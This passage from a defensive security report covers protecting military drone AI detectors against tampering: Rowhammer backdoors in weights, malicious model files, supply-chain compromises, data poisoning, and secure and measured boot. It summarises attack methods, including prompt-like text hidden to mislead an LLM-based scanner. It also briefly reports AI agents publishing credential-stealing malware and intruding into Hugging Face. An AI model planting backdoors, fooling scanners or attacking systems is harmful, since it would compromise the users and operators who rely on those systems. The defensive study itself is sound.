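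Many field models store their weights as 8-bit whole numbers. Flipping one bit moves such a weight by at most 128 steps in a range of 256, so it can't make the weight thousands of times too large. This protects against a sudden collapse in accuracy, which an operator would notice anyway, but not against a backdoor. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that one well-chosen flip could plant a backdoor in a full-precision model. The trigger worked 99.6 percent of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.06 percent. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reported a trigger that worked 98.9 percent of the time on models with lower-precision weights, with no loss of accuracy on average.

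Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ROBBIN* that the attack is less reliable on real memory, because Rowhammer also flips bits that the attacker did not choose and each chip has its own pattern of weak cells. They tested the method of Li and colleagues on three ordinary 8-gigabyte memory modules. It worked well on one module with a small classifier, but on the worst module the trigger succeeded only 66.7 percent of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell from 90 to 64 percent, a drop that would attract attention.

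Roy and colleagues' own method first maps the module's weak cells and plans the attack around them. Its success rate was about 90 percent on all three modules, with ordinary accuracy above 83 percent. However, much of that success was possible without the flips. On one module, the trigger patch alone fooled the unaltered classifier 49 to 62 percent of the time, depending on how the classifier stored its weights.

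It is uncertain whether any of this applies to the drone. Roy and colleagues include edge computing in their threat model but used a desktop PC, and *GPUHammer* found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards. The drone's Jetson Orin has LPDDR5, a type of low-power memory used in phones. Low-power memory is not immune in principle, because researchers have flipped bits in an older generation of phone memory.

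The attacker would also have to map each drone's weak cells separately, so the method is poorly suited to attacking 200 at once. Roy and colleagues also assume the attacker has a copy of the model, although *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) covers attackers who lack one. The unit should test for Rowhammer if it can, but should prioritise malware with root access.

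### What error-correcting memory and runtime checks achieve

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data. The A6000 stores one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. ECC would have repaired all eight flips in *GPUHammer*, but it uses about 6 percent of the memory and slows AI programs by 3 to 10 percent. NVIDIA recommends switching it on.

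*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC is no longer enough on these cards. With ECC off, a more intensive attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation models, up to 23,500 times as many as in the 2025 experiment. Some were close enough together to defeat the check bits. With ECC on, an A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until someone reset it.

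Three flips within the same 16 bytes are rarer and more dangerous, because the circuit may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. After about four days of preparation, the researchers also used uncorrected errors to gain root access to the host computer. They found no flips on the newer cards or other types of graphics memory they tested.

For a drone, ECC would turn most silent changes into repairs and some into crashes. This is usually an improvement, though a detector that crashes over the target has also failed. Lin and colleagues suggest watching for a jump in the number of corrected errors as a sign of tampering, but warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections. ECC does nothing against malware with root access, which writes new weights in the normal way, so the memory calculates matching check bits.

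A runtime integrity check covers that case. A small program hashes the weights in memory at intervals and compares the result with the expected value. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 20-megabyte detector takes 20 milliseconds, less than the time between frames at 30 frames per second, so the drone could run the check every minute.

The weak point is the checking program itself, because malware with root can disable it, show it the clean file, or restore the correct weights just before each check. The program should therefore run inside the trusted execution environment and at unpredictable times. *BARE-AI* (2026) examines performance monitors built into the AI hardware, which might put part of the checking further out of the malware's reach.

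Reloading the model from verified storage before each mission removes any change that exists only in memory, including the backdoors that Roy and colleagues planted. It also destroys the evidence, so an investigator who suspects tampering should copy the memory before restarting the drone.

Roy and colleagues tested another defence, which keeps the model out of memory pages with known weak cells. Ordinary accuracy returned to 91 percent, and only the effect of the trigger patch itself remained. Up to 61 percent of the pages on their modules had weak cells, but a 20-megabyte detector needs only about 5,000 pages of 4 kilobytes each, so a drone should have more than enough pages without them. Mapping every drone's memory to find the weak cells is harder.

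Researchers have studied tampering less than theft. Of the 17 attack studies covered in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, two concern integrity, while about half of the 44 defence studies address model theft.

### What malware has done on military devices

On 31 August 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in four other countries published a joint analysis of Infamous Chisel, malware used in a campaign against the Ukrainian military's Android devices (CISA, 2023). They attributed the malware to Sandworm, a group that the five countries have linked to Russian military intelligence.

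CISA's *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report* describes malware that searched the device about once a day for documents, pictures and databases and sent them out, along with data from messaging apps, browsers and apps specific to the Ukrainian military. It also recorded the device's location, hardware details and installed apps. Every ten minutes it looked for settings files in JSON format, and about every two days it scanned the local network for other machines. The operators could log in to the device through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

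The malware survived restarts by replacing netd, a program that manages Android's network connections. Android starts netd automatically with root privileges, so the malware received them too. It then launched the original netd under another name, so the network kept working. Replacing netd required elevated privileges, and the components that the agencies analysed did not perform that step themselves. CISA rated the malware as low to medium in sophistication and noted little effort to hide it. The attackers may not have needed to hide it, since many Android devices have no program that looks for intrusions.

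The report describes theft and remote access, but no change to an AI model, its inputs or its results. Even so, malware that runs as root on a soldier's tablet already has the level of access that Costales and colleagues assumed. They also assumed that the attacker has a copy of the model, which malware could get by stealing files, among other ways.

| What malware does | Best evidence | Would it work on the example drone? |
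|---|---|---|
| Steals files, credentials and settings | Field: Infamous Chisel | Yes, for anything the drone stores unencrypted or unlocks for running programs |
| Survives a restart inside a system program | Field: Infamous Chisel | Only if the drone starts without checking that program |
| Alters preprocessing or a stored model | Laboratory: real mobile apps | Probably, if the drone loads unsigned files |
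| Overwrites weights in memory | Laboratory: ordinary computers | Plausible with root and a copy of the model |
| Flips bits without root | Laboratory: workstation cards and a desktop PC | Unknown for the drone's type of memory |

The lack of a field case of model tampering here is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Infamous Chisel left strange programs and files that analysts could find, whereas changing a few weights in memory would leave neither. But an intelligence service that can already read an enemy's messages and positions has good reason not to alter the model's results, because doing so could reveal its access. The unit should first block the proven route of attack by preventing anyone from replacing system programs and limiting what a stolen credential can open. Those measures also make it harder to get the root access that most model tampering requires.

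## Keeping malicious code out of the build and the model file

A drone will accept a malicious program that carries a valid signature, so the unit has to keep malicious code and altered models out of a release before the signing service approves it. Most of this work happens on the build server, where malicious code can arrive in open-source libraries or in the model file.

### Model files that run code

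A model is mostly a set of numbers, but some file formats store instructions along with them. The best known is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. The steps can import and call almost any function on the computer. This helps with rebuilding complicated objects, but it also lets an attacker run any program with the permissions of the account that loaded the model.

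Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It found pickle files in 9.3 percent of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 44.9 percent in March 2025, but it included older repositories, so the two figures don't show how fast pickle is disappearing.

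Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, removes the risk that loading a model file will run malicious code stored in it. The file holds only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, so the loader copies numbers into memory without executing anything from the file. A loader can still have bugs, though independent auditors have reviewed the format.

Changing a model's file format doesn't protect against malicious code in the other files that come with it. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found that an AI agent had published credential-stealing "models" on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that Python files beside the model could run before the loader read any weights, if the user had allowed code from the repository to run. The unit should leave that permission off and copy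 only the files it needs.

Data-only files can also hide a malicious program, though they don't run it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of 3.27 million repositories that found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for language models. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of the file, and later altered the template that frames each prompt so that the model would print the command for unpacking the trojan. A vehicle detector has no such template, but the build can still reject any model file with unexplained extra bytes.

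Teams that have to use a pickle file can load it in PyTorch's weights-only mode, which permits only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4 percent of 1,426 pickle-only repositories contained a model this mode would reject, and that some libraries switch the mode off so their models will load. Their tool, PickleBall, works out a list of permitted functions suited to each library. It blocked every malicious model in their test and loaded 79.8 percent of the harmless ones. However, Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall rejected 36 of the 51 models from YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a flaw in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0 that let a crafted file corrupt memory, and possibly run code, even in weights-only mode, so older versions need updating.

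The unit should save its own models as Safetensors and convert any outside pickle file once, on a disposable machine with no network and no credentials. Only the converted file should reach the build server. Malicious code could still alter the weights during the conversion, so the unit should trust the converted file no more than the original.

### What scanners catch and miss

A model scanner inspects a file for dangerous instructions before anyone loads it. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models. The counts of malicious files below are calculated from their published rates.

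| Scanner | Malicious files called safe | Malicious files it could not scan | Harmless files flagged, of those scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 | 9 | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 0 | 7 | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 1 | 9 | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

PickleScan's published miss rate is zero because it excludes files the scanner couldn't process. Seven of the malicious files exploited differences in how scanners and AI frameworks find the instructions inside a packaged model, and none of the three older scanners could process those files. The build server should therefore reject any file that a scanner can't process.

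False alarms are a particular nuisance for a team that works with object detectors. Hugging Face had labelled 21 harmless models "unsafe", most of them versions of YOLO, and the three older scanners flagged all 21. These scanners react to the name of a function that attackers use but that YOLO also uses legitimately. A technician who sees this warning on every harmless detector will probably learn to ignore it.

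DITTO follows the loading steps without carrying out the risky ones, then uses a language model to judge what the steps are for. Its accuracy depends on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious files, most of them harmless demonstrations of an attack, but with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also hide text in the file to influence the language model's judgement. The default model resisted this in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues concede that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

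Scanners can also misclassify a file because of its name. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PickleScan classified a malicious pickle file as "not a pickle" because of its extension. None of these scanners checks the weights for backdoors.

### The Ultralytics compromise

The Ultralytics library trains and runs YOLO detectors, so a drone team could easily have it on a build server. On the evening of 4 December 2024, version 8.3.41 appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where most Python developers get their libraries. It contained a program that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Woodruff (2025) reports in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* that this release stayed up for more than twelve hours and its replacement, 8.3.42, for one hour. The replacement was meant to fix the problem but contained the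 same malware.

The security failure was in the build stage. Ultralytics kept its source code on GitHub, which can run automated tasks when an outsider proposes a change. One of those tasks had access to the project's credentials, and the attacker used it to steal credentials and plant files in a cache of components that the release build reused. The build then put the malicious code into the package. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) confirms that the code was in the published release but not in the public repository, so a review of the source would have missed it. Nesbitt (2026), in *github actions security in python packages*, adds that the project had fixed the underlying flaw in August 2024 but reintroduced it ten days after the public warning.

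Both releases had valid attestations, signed statements of which automated process had published them. Ultralytics' chief executive said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024) reports Woodruff's reply that the attestations were valid and the project's build practices were to blame. The attestations correctly recorded that the official process had published the packages, but they couldn't show that someone had tampered with that process.

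The attestations did help investigators narrow their search. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), they showed that the malicious code had entered either through the source repository or during the build. The attacker later uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, using an old access token that the project had never cancelled. Those two releases had no attestations and matched no activity in the source repository, so anyone who knew to check for both could have spotted them.

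People found the malware by other means. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* traces the first alert to ComfyUI, a program that depends on the library. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* credits a developer who compared the PyPI package with the code on GitHub. Other users noticed that Google Colab, a service for running Python online, had blocked systems running YOLO.

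Woodruff considers it very lucky that the attacker chose something so easy to notice. Code that slightly altered each detector as its owner saved it would have used almost no computing power, so Colab would have had no reason to block anyone.

Nesbitt lists six similar attacks in which a compromised automated build put a malicious package on PyPI, five of them between March and May 2026. In October 2026 it happened to LiteLLM, a library that connects software to AI models. According to the maintainers' account, summarised in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026), an attacker used stolen developer credentials to point the official release process at a lookalike repository, and the process built, signed and published that repository's code. The malware ran in every Python program on the machine, including those that never used LiteLLM. Malware in an unrelated library on the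 build server could therefore have reached the detector.

### Fixing the inputs and isolating the build

The first control is to pin every dependency by recording the exact version and hash of each library, so that the build stops if a file differs. A build pinned to Ultralytics 8.3.40 would not have picked up the malicious 8.3.41. Pinning does not help a team that updates its pins while a malicious version is available, so it makes sense to wait a week before adopting a new version. That would have avoided both 8.3.41 and the malicious LiteLLM release, which was available for about two hours. The delay only works if somebody else discovers the problem first, and urgent security fixes need an exception.

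Downloaded models also need to be pinned to a recorded hash. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, but the hash would let the unit check for itself that the models it uses have not been altered.

Malicious code can enter through build tools, which are easy to overlook. According to Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026), attackers exploited a build component of the security scanner Trivy in March 2026, stole credentials and used them to put a backdoor in LiteLLM. Nesbitt found that 91 percent of the Python projects using outside build components on GitHub referred to at least one by a label that the component's owner could move to different code.

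The second control is to isolate the build. It should run on a fresh machine without internet access, take its inputs from an internal store of approved files, and never reuse a cache that a less trusted task could have written. A separate job should sign the finished package and run nothing else. Short-lived credentials are safer than permanent ones, but Nesbitt describes a May 2026 compromise in which malicious code inside the publishing job took the temporary credential from memory.

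A second person should approve each release, using a hardware key that malware on a laptop cannot copy. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the October attackers used stolen tokens to both submit and approve their packages.

Building the release on two separate machines and comparing the files can expose an intruder on one of the machines. This works well for ordinary programs if the team removes differences such as timestamps. It is harder for a packaged detector because TensorRT times several ways of doing each calculation and keeps the fastest, so two untampered builds may produce different files. The unit can still require both builds to start from weights with the same hash, then check that the two packaged models give nearly the same boxes on the same images.

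### Listing what went into the release

A bill of materials is a list of everything in a release. Software teams have used such lists for years, and the two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover models and datasets as well. For the detector, the list should contain at least the following:

| Component | What to record | What it lets the unit do later |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries and build tools | Version, hash and download source | Find every release that used a compromised package |
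| Pretrained model | Publisher, file format and hash | Find detectors that started from a bad model |
| Training and test data | Dataset version, source of each frame and labeller | Remove one source's frames and retrain |
| Training run | Code version, settings and machine | Repeat the training elsewhere |
| Packaged model | Hashes before and after packaging, compiler version | Match a drone's file to the weights behind it |

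Neely asks whether a company affected by an incident like LiteLLM's could list the systems that used the library and the keys it would have to change. With a bill of materials, the company could list the systems within minutes. But a bill of materials doesn't detect an attack, and it would have correctly listed an infected release as "Ultralytics 8.3.41".

### Signing the model and recording its build

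The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to verify that a model is authentic and unaltered. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the software hashes every file in the model and writes the paths and hashes into a manifest. It then signs the manifest, so one signature covers every file and verification fails if even one is swapped.

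OpenSSF's model-signing tool supports models of any format and size, and signers can use their own keys, certificates or Sigstore, a service that records signatures in a public log. An army unit will probably prefer its own keys, since outsiders could see from a public log when it releases a model. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, is labelled "alpha", so the unit should test it thoroughly before using it. Google (2025) planned to extend the approach to datasets.

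The unit should sign the weights as soon as training ends and then sign the packaged model, because packaging creates a new file. The second signature should also cover the confidence threshold, the list of vehicle types and the preprocessing code. How the drones receive and verify the signed release is a separate problem.

Build provenance goes further than a signature by recording how a file was built, including the source version, the build instructions and the system that ran them. The build system signs this record itself. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* that PyPI added a security tab and provenance warnings in November 2026. According to OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026), the aim is to make these records understandable to users.

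A warning on a web page only helps if somebody reads it, so the unit can set its build server to refuse any package that has no provenance or whose provenance doesn't match the expected repository and build process. This rule would have rejected Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. It also can't assess the many packages whose developers don't publish provenance, so someone has to review those by hand.

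### Trusting the device and trusting the file

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* argues that before releasing a model or its keys to a device, an owner has to decide separately whether to trust the runtime (the device and the software that will execute the model) and whether to trust the artefact, such as the weights. Remote attestation, which is signed evidence from the device about what it is running, addresses trust in the runtime, and provenance addresses trust in the artefact.

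Checking only the device or only the model's provenance leaves a gap. A drone can have unmodified firmware, pass attestation, and still run a detector that an intruder altered on the build server. Malware on a drone can also delete a detector's bounding boxes after inference, even if the detector's provenance is sound.

Microsoft treats the build server as another runtime, which has to provide evidence about its own state. The machine that built the server's software must be checked too, and so on back to hardware that the owner accepts. This would have addressed the weakness in the Ultralytics attestations, which identified the build process without showing whether it was clean. But it requires build machines that can report their state reliably, and someone has to define every acceptable state in advance. It would also miss a poisoned cache if the measurements didn't include the cache.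 Microsoft sells products for this kind of verification, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument for checking both which process built the software and whether that process was clean doesn't depend on whose products the owner buys.

### When the model was bad before anyone signed it

Suppose an outside labeller leaves every truck with a certain marking unlabelled, and the detector learns to ignore such trucks. Even if the training code is genuine, the build is isolated and the provenance is accurate, the poisoned model will still be signed, and the drones will protect it from tampering just as they would a good model.

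The unit can address the problem in the dataset itself by recording who supplied and labelled each frame and having a second person check a random sample. Checking 1 percent of 5 million frames means looking at 50,000, which takes about 417 hours at 30 seconds each. If 500 frames are bad, the sample has about a 99 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^500). If only 50 are bad, the chance falls to about 40 percent, and the checker still has to notice the missing label. Sampling each labeller's work separately makes better use of the time, because a dishonest labeller's bad frames will be concentrated in that person's work.

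Independent retraining means that another team trains a second detector on different machines and compares the results. If both teams use the same poisoned frames, both detectors may learn the same fault, so the comparison only exposes tampering with the training process. Separately collected and labelled data would give much better protection but cost far more than the extra computing. Reviewing the disagreements also takes time. If two untampered detectors are each right on 95 percent of images and their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be wrong on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 percent, of images. In a test set of 5,000, that is 475 images to review.

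Behavioural tests cost less and can run before every release, but they can miss a trigger that they don't include. A unit that can afford only one of these measures should probably choose the record of who supplied and labelled each frame. If poisoning is discovered later, the unit can remove the frames that the responsible person supplied or labelled and retrain on the rest.

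## Checking software at start-up

An attacker who cannot get malicious code into a signed release can try to replace the software installed on the drone. An enemy who captures a drone can rewrite its storage, and so can malware running as root. Checks at start-up can stop the altered software from running.

A drone can use both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot checks the signature of each stage of the start-up software before running it, while measured boot records a hash of each stage so that others can later check what ran.

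### From the chip to the operating system

Every check needs a program to carry it out, and an attacker could have altered that program too. Engineers get around this by building the first check into the hardware. They call the component whose correctness every later check assumes the root of trust. On the example drone's Jetson Orin, the full chain would work like this, with the first four steps following NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*:

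1. When the power comes on, the chip runs its boot ROM, a program that NVIDIA builds into the silicon. Malware cannot overwrite it.
2. The boot ROM reads the owner's public key from storage, hashes it and compares the result with a hash held in the chip's fuses. The hash takes up less room than the key: 64 bytes, against 384 for an RSA key of the size Jetson uses.
3. The boot ROM uses the key to check the signature on the bootloader, which prepares the rest of the computer, and then runs it.
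4. The bootloader's last stage, called UEFI, checks the signatures on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and on the start-up files that the kernel needs before it can read the main disk.
5. Linux checks the AI runtime and the detector's application before starting them, and the application checks the weights and settings before loading them.

Burning a fuse permanently changes a bit from 0 to 1. A stored value of 1 (binary 001) can therefore become 3 (011) or 5 (101), but never 4 (100).

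To switch on secure boot, engineers need to burn the SecurityMode fuse as well as the key's hash. According to NVIDIA's *Boot ROM Core Concept*, the boot ROM checks the hash of its configuration table on every board, but requires a signature only on production boards with this fuse burned. An attacker who edits the table can recalculate the hash. A drone that left the factory without this fuse burned will therefore run an attacker's bootloader, even if the developers signed their own. The fuse also blocks most later fuse changes, so engineers need to burn the others first.

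An Orin can hold the hashes of three public keys, and it accepts software signed with any of the matching private keys until the owner cancels that key. If the factory burned all three hashes, the owner can cancel the first two keys, but never the third. A thief who obtained the third private key could sign bootloaders for all 200 drones for as long as they are in service, so that key should stay offline in a safe. The newer Jetson Thor can hold sixteen keys, fifteen of which the owner can cancel.

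UEFI uses a separate set of keys. A platform key authorises a second key, which authorises the list of keys that may sign operating-system files. An owner can switch on the UEFI checks without the fuse-based ones, but NVIDIA strongly recommends using both, because without the fuse-based checks an attacker could install a version of UEFI that checks nothing. If engineers switch on the UEFI checks while installing the software, only a reinstallation can remove them, but if they do it later from Linux, someone with access to the setup menu can switch them off.

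### Where the chain usually stops

NVIDIA lists the files that UEFI checks: the operating-system loader and its settings, the kernel, a description of the hardware, and the early start-up files. The list does not include CUDA, TensorRT, the detector's application, the weights or the confidence threshold. NVIDIA leaves step 5 to the drone's builder, so a drone set up exactly as the documentation describes can pass every check and then load a model that an enemy has swapped in.

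The builder can cover most of the remaining software at once by putting the operating system's programs, the runtime and the application on a read-only partition. The signed start-up files then contain a hash of that partition, so UEFI's signature check indirectly protects everything on it. Linux supports this with dm-verity, which Texas Instruments' *Linux SDK for AM62L* includes in the chain of trust for one of the company's embedded processors. Logs and footage have to go on a separate, writable partition.

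The weights can sit on the read-only partition too, but a unit that updates its detector more often than its operating system will probably want them in a separate signed package. The application can check that package with a public key stored on the read-only partition. It must then load exactly the bytes it checked, because malware could swap the file if the application reopened it after the check.

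Some developers let each device run TensorRT the first time it starts, which produces an unsigned packaged model. The unit should instead package the model centrally for each type of drone.

Settings are hard to check because they change between missions. One solution is to put limits in the signed release, such as a confidence threshold between 0.3 and 0.6, and let the operator choose any value within them. Malware could still choose the worst permitted value, but it couldn't raise the threshold to 0.99, which would suppress nearly all detections.

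Accelerators often run small programs of their own, called firmware. Linux drivers commonly load this firmware from the main disk, in which case the read-only partition protects it. Firmware stored on the accelerator needs its own check, and Oesch and colleagues warn that measuring only the main processor leaves an attached accelerator unchecked. NVIDIA's guide to Jetson Linux 39.2 has a separate chapter on authenticating the PVA, a vision accelerator. The unit should ask the drone's maker how each accelerator gets its firmware and what checks that firmware.

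Disk encryption doesn't fill these gaps. It hides the files from someone who removes the storage chip, but malware with root access can still replace the model, because the system encrypts whatever the malware writes and decrypts it as usual at the next start.

### What it costs to check a large model

The example detector is small enough to hash in a fraction of a second, so there is no reason to skip the check. A soldier's tablet might carry a 4 GiB language model, which takes about 8.6 seconds to hash at 500 megabytes per second. Someone who needs the tablet quickly would notice that delay.

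A hash tree avoids reading the whole file in advance. The developer splits the model into blocks of 4 KiB, which gives 1,048,576 blocks, and hashes each one. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 of them fit in a 4 KiB block, and the tree has three levels:

| Level | Hashes it holds | Blocks it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 1,048,576, one for each block of the model | 8,192 |
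| Middle | 8,192, one for each bottom block | 64 |
| Top | 64, one for each middle block | 1 |

The developer signs the root hash, which is the hash of the single top block. The whole tree adds about 34 megabytes, or 0.8 percent of the model's size.

When the tablet reads a block of the model, it hashes the block and compares the result with the entry in the bottom level. It then checks that bottom block against the middle level, and so on up to the signed root. Hashing these four blocks takes about 33 microseconds at the same speed. Later reads are usually faster because the tablet can keep the tree blocks it has already checked.

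A hash tree doesn't reduce the total amount of hashing. A program that needs every weight before giving its first answer still has to hash the whole model, and the tree adds a little more. The tree saves time at start-up only when the program can begin work with part of the model loaded. It also has the advantage of checking each block again whenever the tablet rereads it from storage. Neither method detects a change to weights that are already in memory.

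A full hash also finds a corrupted block before take-off, whereas a tree finds it only when the program reads that block, perhaps mid-flight. For a detector this small, the full hash is the better choice.

### Recording what ran

Secure boot either starts a program or refuses to, but it doesn't leave a record that others can trust. Measured boot provides this record, which lets the unit tell afterwards which of several validly signed versions a drone started with.

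Jetson keeps the record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and measurements. A program cannot write a value of its choice into one of the TPM's measurement registers. It can only submit a hash, which the TPM combines with what is already there:

new value = hash(old value followed by the submitted hash)

Each stage submits the next stage's hash before running it, so a malicious kernel's hash is already in the register when the kernel starts. The kernel cannot remove it without restarting the drone. Changing any stage, or the order of the stages, changes the register's final value.

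Suppose a developer signed a test version of the software with a remote login left open. Secure boot accepts that version because its signature is valid, but measured boot produces a register value that differs from that of the official release. A ground station that compares the two values can refuse to send the drone on a mission. The comparison must happen on another machine, through remote attestation, because a compromised drone could falsely report a match. The application can also add hashes of the weights and settings to the record.

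On Jetson Orin, the TPM is a program that runs inside the trusted execution environment. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* explains that the first boot stages run before the TPM is ready, so they write their measurements to a log that the TPM takes over later. An attacker who controlled one of those stages could put false entries in the log. Measured boot on this hardware therefore depends on secure boot and can't replace it.

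Measured boot can also easily seem to be working when it isn't. In *fTPM still failing with 0xffff0008 after EKS/EKB regeneration*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a developer with an Orin Nano found that the TPM responded but the registers for the boot stages contained only zeros, which suggested that no stage had submitted anything. In *Measured Boot Implementation with OP-TEE and TF-A on Jetson Orin Nano*, another developer, nik01flink, was advised to read the registers as a check.

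Upgrades can also cause problems. The edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* for newer releases warns that the way the TPM generates its RSA identity key changed between Jetson Linux 36.4.4 and 38.4. If a unit upgrades its drones without planning for this, its own servers could stop recognising them.

### Faults that skip a check

A signature check ends in a decision to continue or stop. If an attacker makes the processor miscalculate at that moment, the chip may continue when it should have stopped. An attacker can do this by disturbing the power supply very briefly, a technique called voltage glitching. Smartcard makers were already defending against such attacks around 2000.

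Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, tested the Tegra X2, the chip in NVIDIA's Jetson TX2 module and in some driver-assistance and infotainment computers. They found a hidden bootloader that NVIDIA uses for testing and disables with fuses in finished products. A voltage glitch made the chip get the wrong result from the fuse check and start this bootloader. The bootloader runs any code it receives with the highest privileges and without checking for a signature, so the owner's signing key offered no protection.

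Bittner and colleagues called their equipment "cheap and readily available" but gave no price. Their first success took about eight hours of automated attempts. After that they could repeat the attack in under ten seconds, fast enough for a hidden circuit on the board to do so every time the device starts. They recovered the complete boot ROM and the keys needed to decrypt the next stage. They say an attacker could combine these with the fuse values they had read out to decrypt the device maker's own boot software as well.

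NVIDIA reproduced the attack and said that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. That would include the drone's Orin, but the researchers did not test the claim. They describe voltage sensors that can shut the chip down when they detect a glitch, and software that makes each important decision twice. They do not expect either protection to stop every attack, and they recommend using both. They had seen most of the software measures in leaked code for the X1+, an updated version of the previous chip, but the X2 had none of them.

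Owners of older devices can coat the board in tough epoxy and shield the power lines with metal. An attacker who only needs to break one device can get around this by moving the chip to a new board.

In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin showed a similar attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer, gaining root access with equipment that cost about 600 euros. They recovered program code, the key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers, and user data, including a video that a previous owner had deleted. At that price, an army that regularly captures drones can afford to try the same attack on every model it finds. The unit should assume that an enemy with enough captured drones will eventually get past secure boot on one of them, which is another reason to give each drone its own keys.

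### Keys that should never have shipped

In July 2024 the firmware security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key as their UEFI platform key, a problem it named PKfail. The key came from American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to many manufacturers, and its label included the words "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of the key had leaked online. Anyone with that half and administrator access to one of these machines could authorise their own signing key and then start malicious software with secure boot switched on.

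The cryptography was sound and the checks ran correctly, so every affected machine would have passed a test that only confirmed secure boot was on. The same mistake is easy to make on a drone, because Jetson uses the same arrangement of UEFI keys. NVIDIA's instructions include sample keys and fuse values, including an authentication key made up entirely of zeros, and label several of them as for demonstration only. An engineer in a hurry could copy one into a production file, and the drone would still start normally.

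### Flaws in the chip and in the signed code

Some edge devices run their model on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer sets by loading a configuration file. In 2020 researchers published Starbleed, an attack on two families of Xilinx FPGAs. Oesch and colleagues report that it broke both the secrecy and the authenticity of these files, using only the interface through which the chip receives them. An attacker could therefore read the design and load an altered one. The flaw was in the design of the protection, so good key management would not have prevented the attack. Encrypting the configuration file also does not protect weights that the FPGA loads from separate memory.

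Signed code can contain ordinary bugs, which are the failure most likely to affect the example drone. *CVE-2026-24154*, a March 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in Jetson's early start-up files. The flaw let someone with physical access but no account on the device interfere with start-up and possibly run code. NVIDIA fixed it in releases 35.6.4 and 36.5.

Both of those releases still had a second flaw in the same start-up files. Kaiser's *Security Advisory*, published by the security company ONEKEY in September 2026, showed that NVIDIA's signed start-up script handled one of its inputs unsafely. Someone with physical access to the device could gain root access early in the start-up process and recover the key to the encrypted disk. Every signature check still passed because the script was genuine and its signature did not cover everything it read.

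The repair took months. Kaiser reported the flaw on 20 May, and on 2 June NVIDIA released Jetson Linux 39.2, which still had the flaw. When ONEKEY published the details on 3 September, NVIDIA had fixed three of the four affected release lines but not the 38 series, which runs on Thor modules.

Owners who cannot install the fix can block access to the setup menu with a password and a zero start-up delay. Kaiser also recommends that owners facing capable attackers burn their own key into the OemK1 fuse, which protects a store of settings and secrets, and ideally set the SecurityMode fuse. A drone that still has the default OemK1 key has much the same weakness as the machines in PKfail.

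Security fixes can also disrupt an AI system. According to NVIDIA's *JetPack releases with Security Fixes*, release 36.4.7 repaired two earlier flaws, but users reported camera problems after installing it. NVIDIA told those affected to go back to 36.4.4, which lacks the repairs. A reconnaissance unit has to test each release with its own cameras, and may have to choose between software with a known flaw and a drone whose cameras don't work.

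| Failure | Hardware | Access needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
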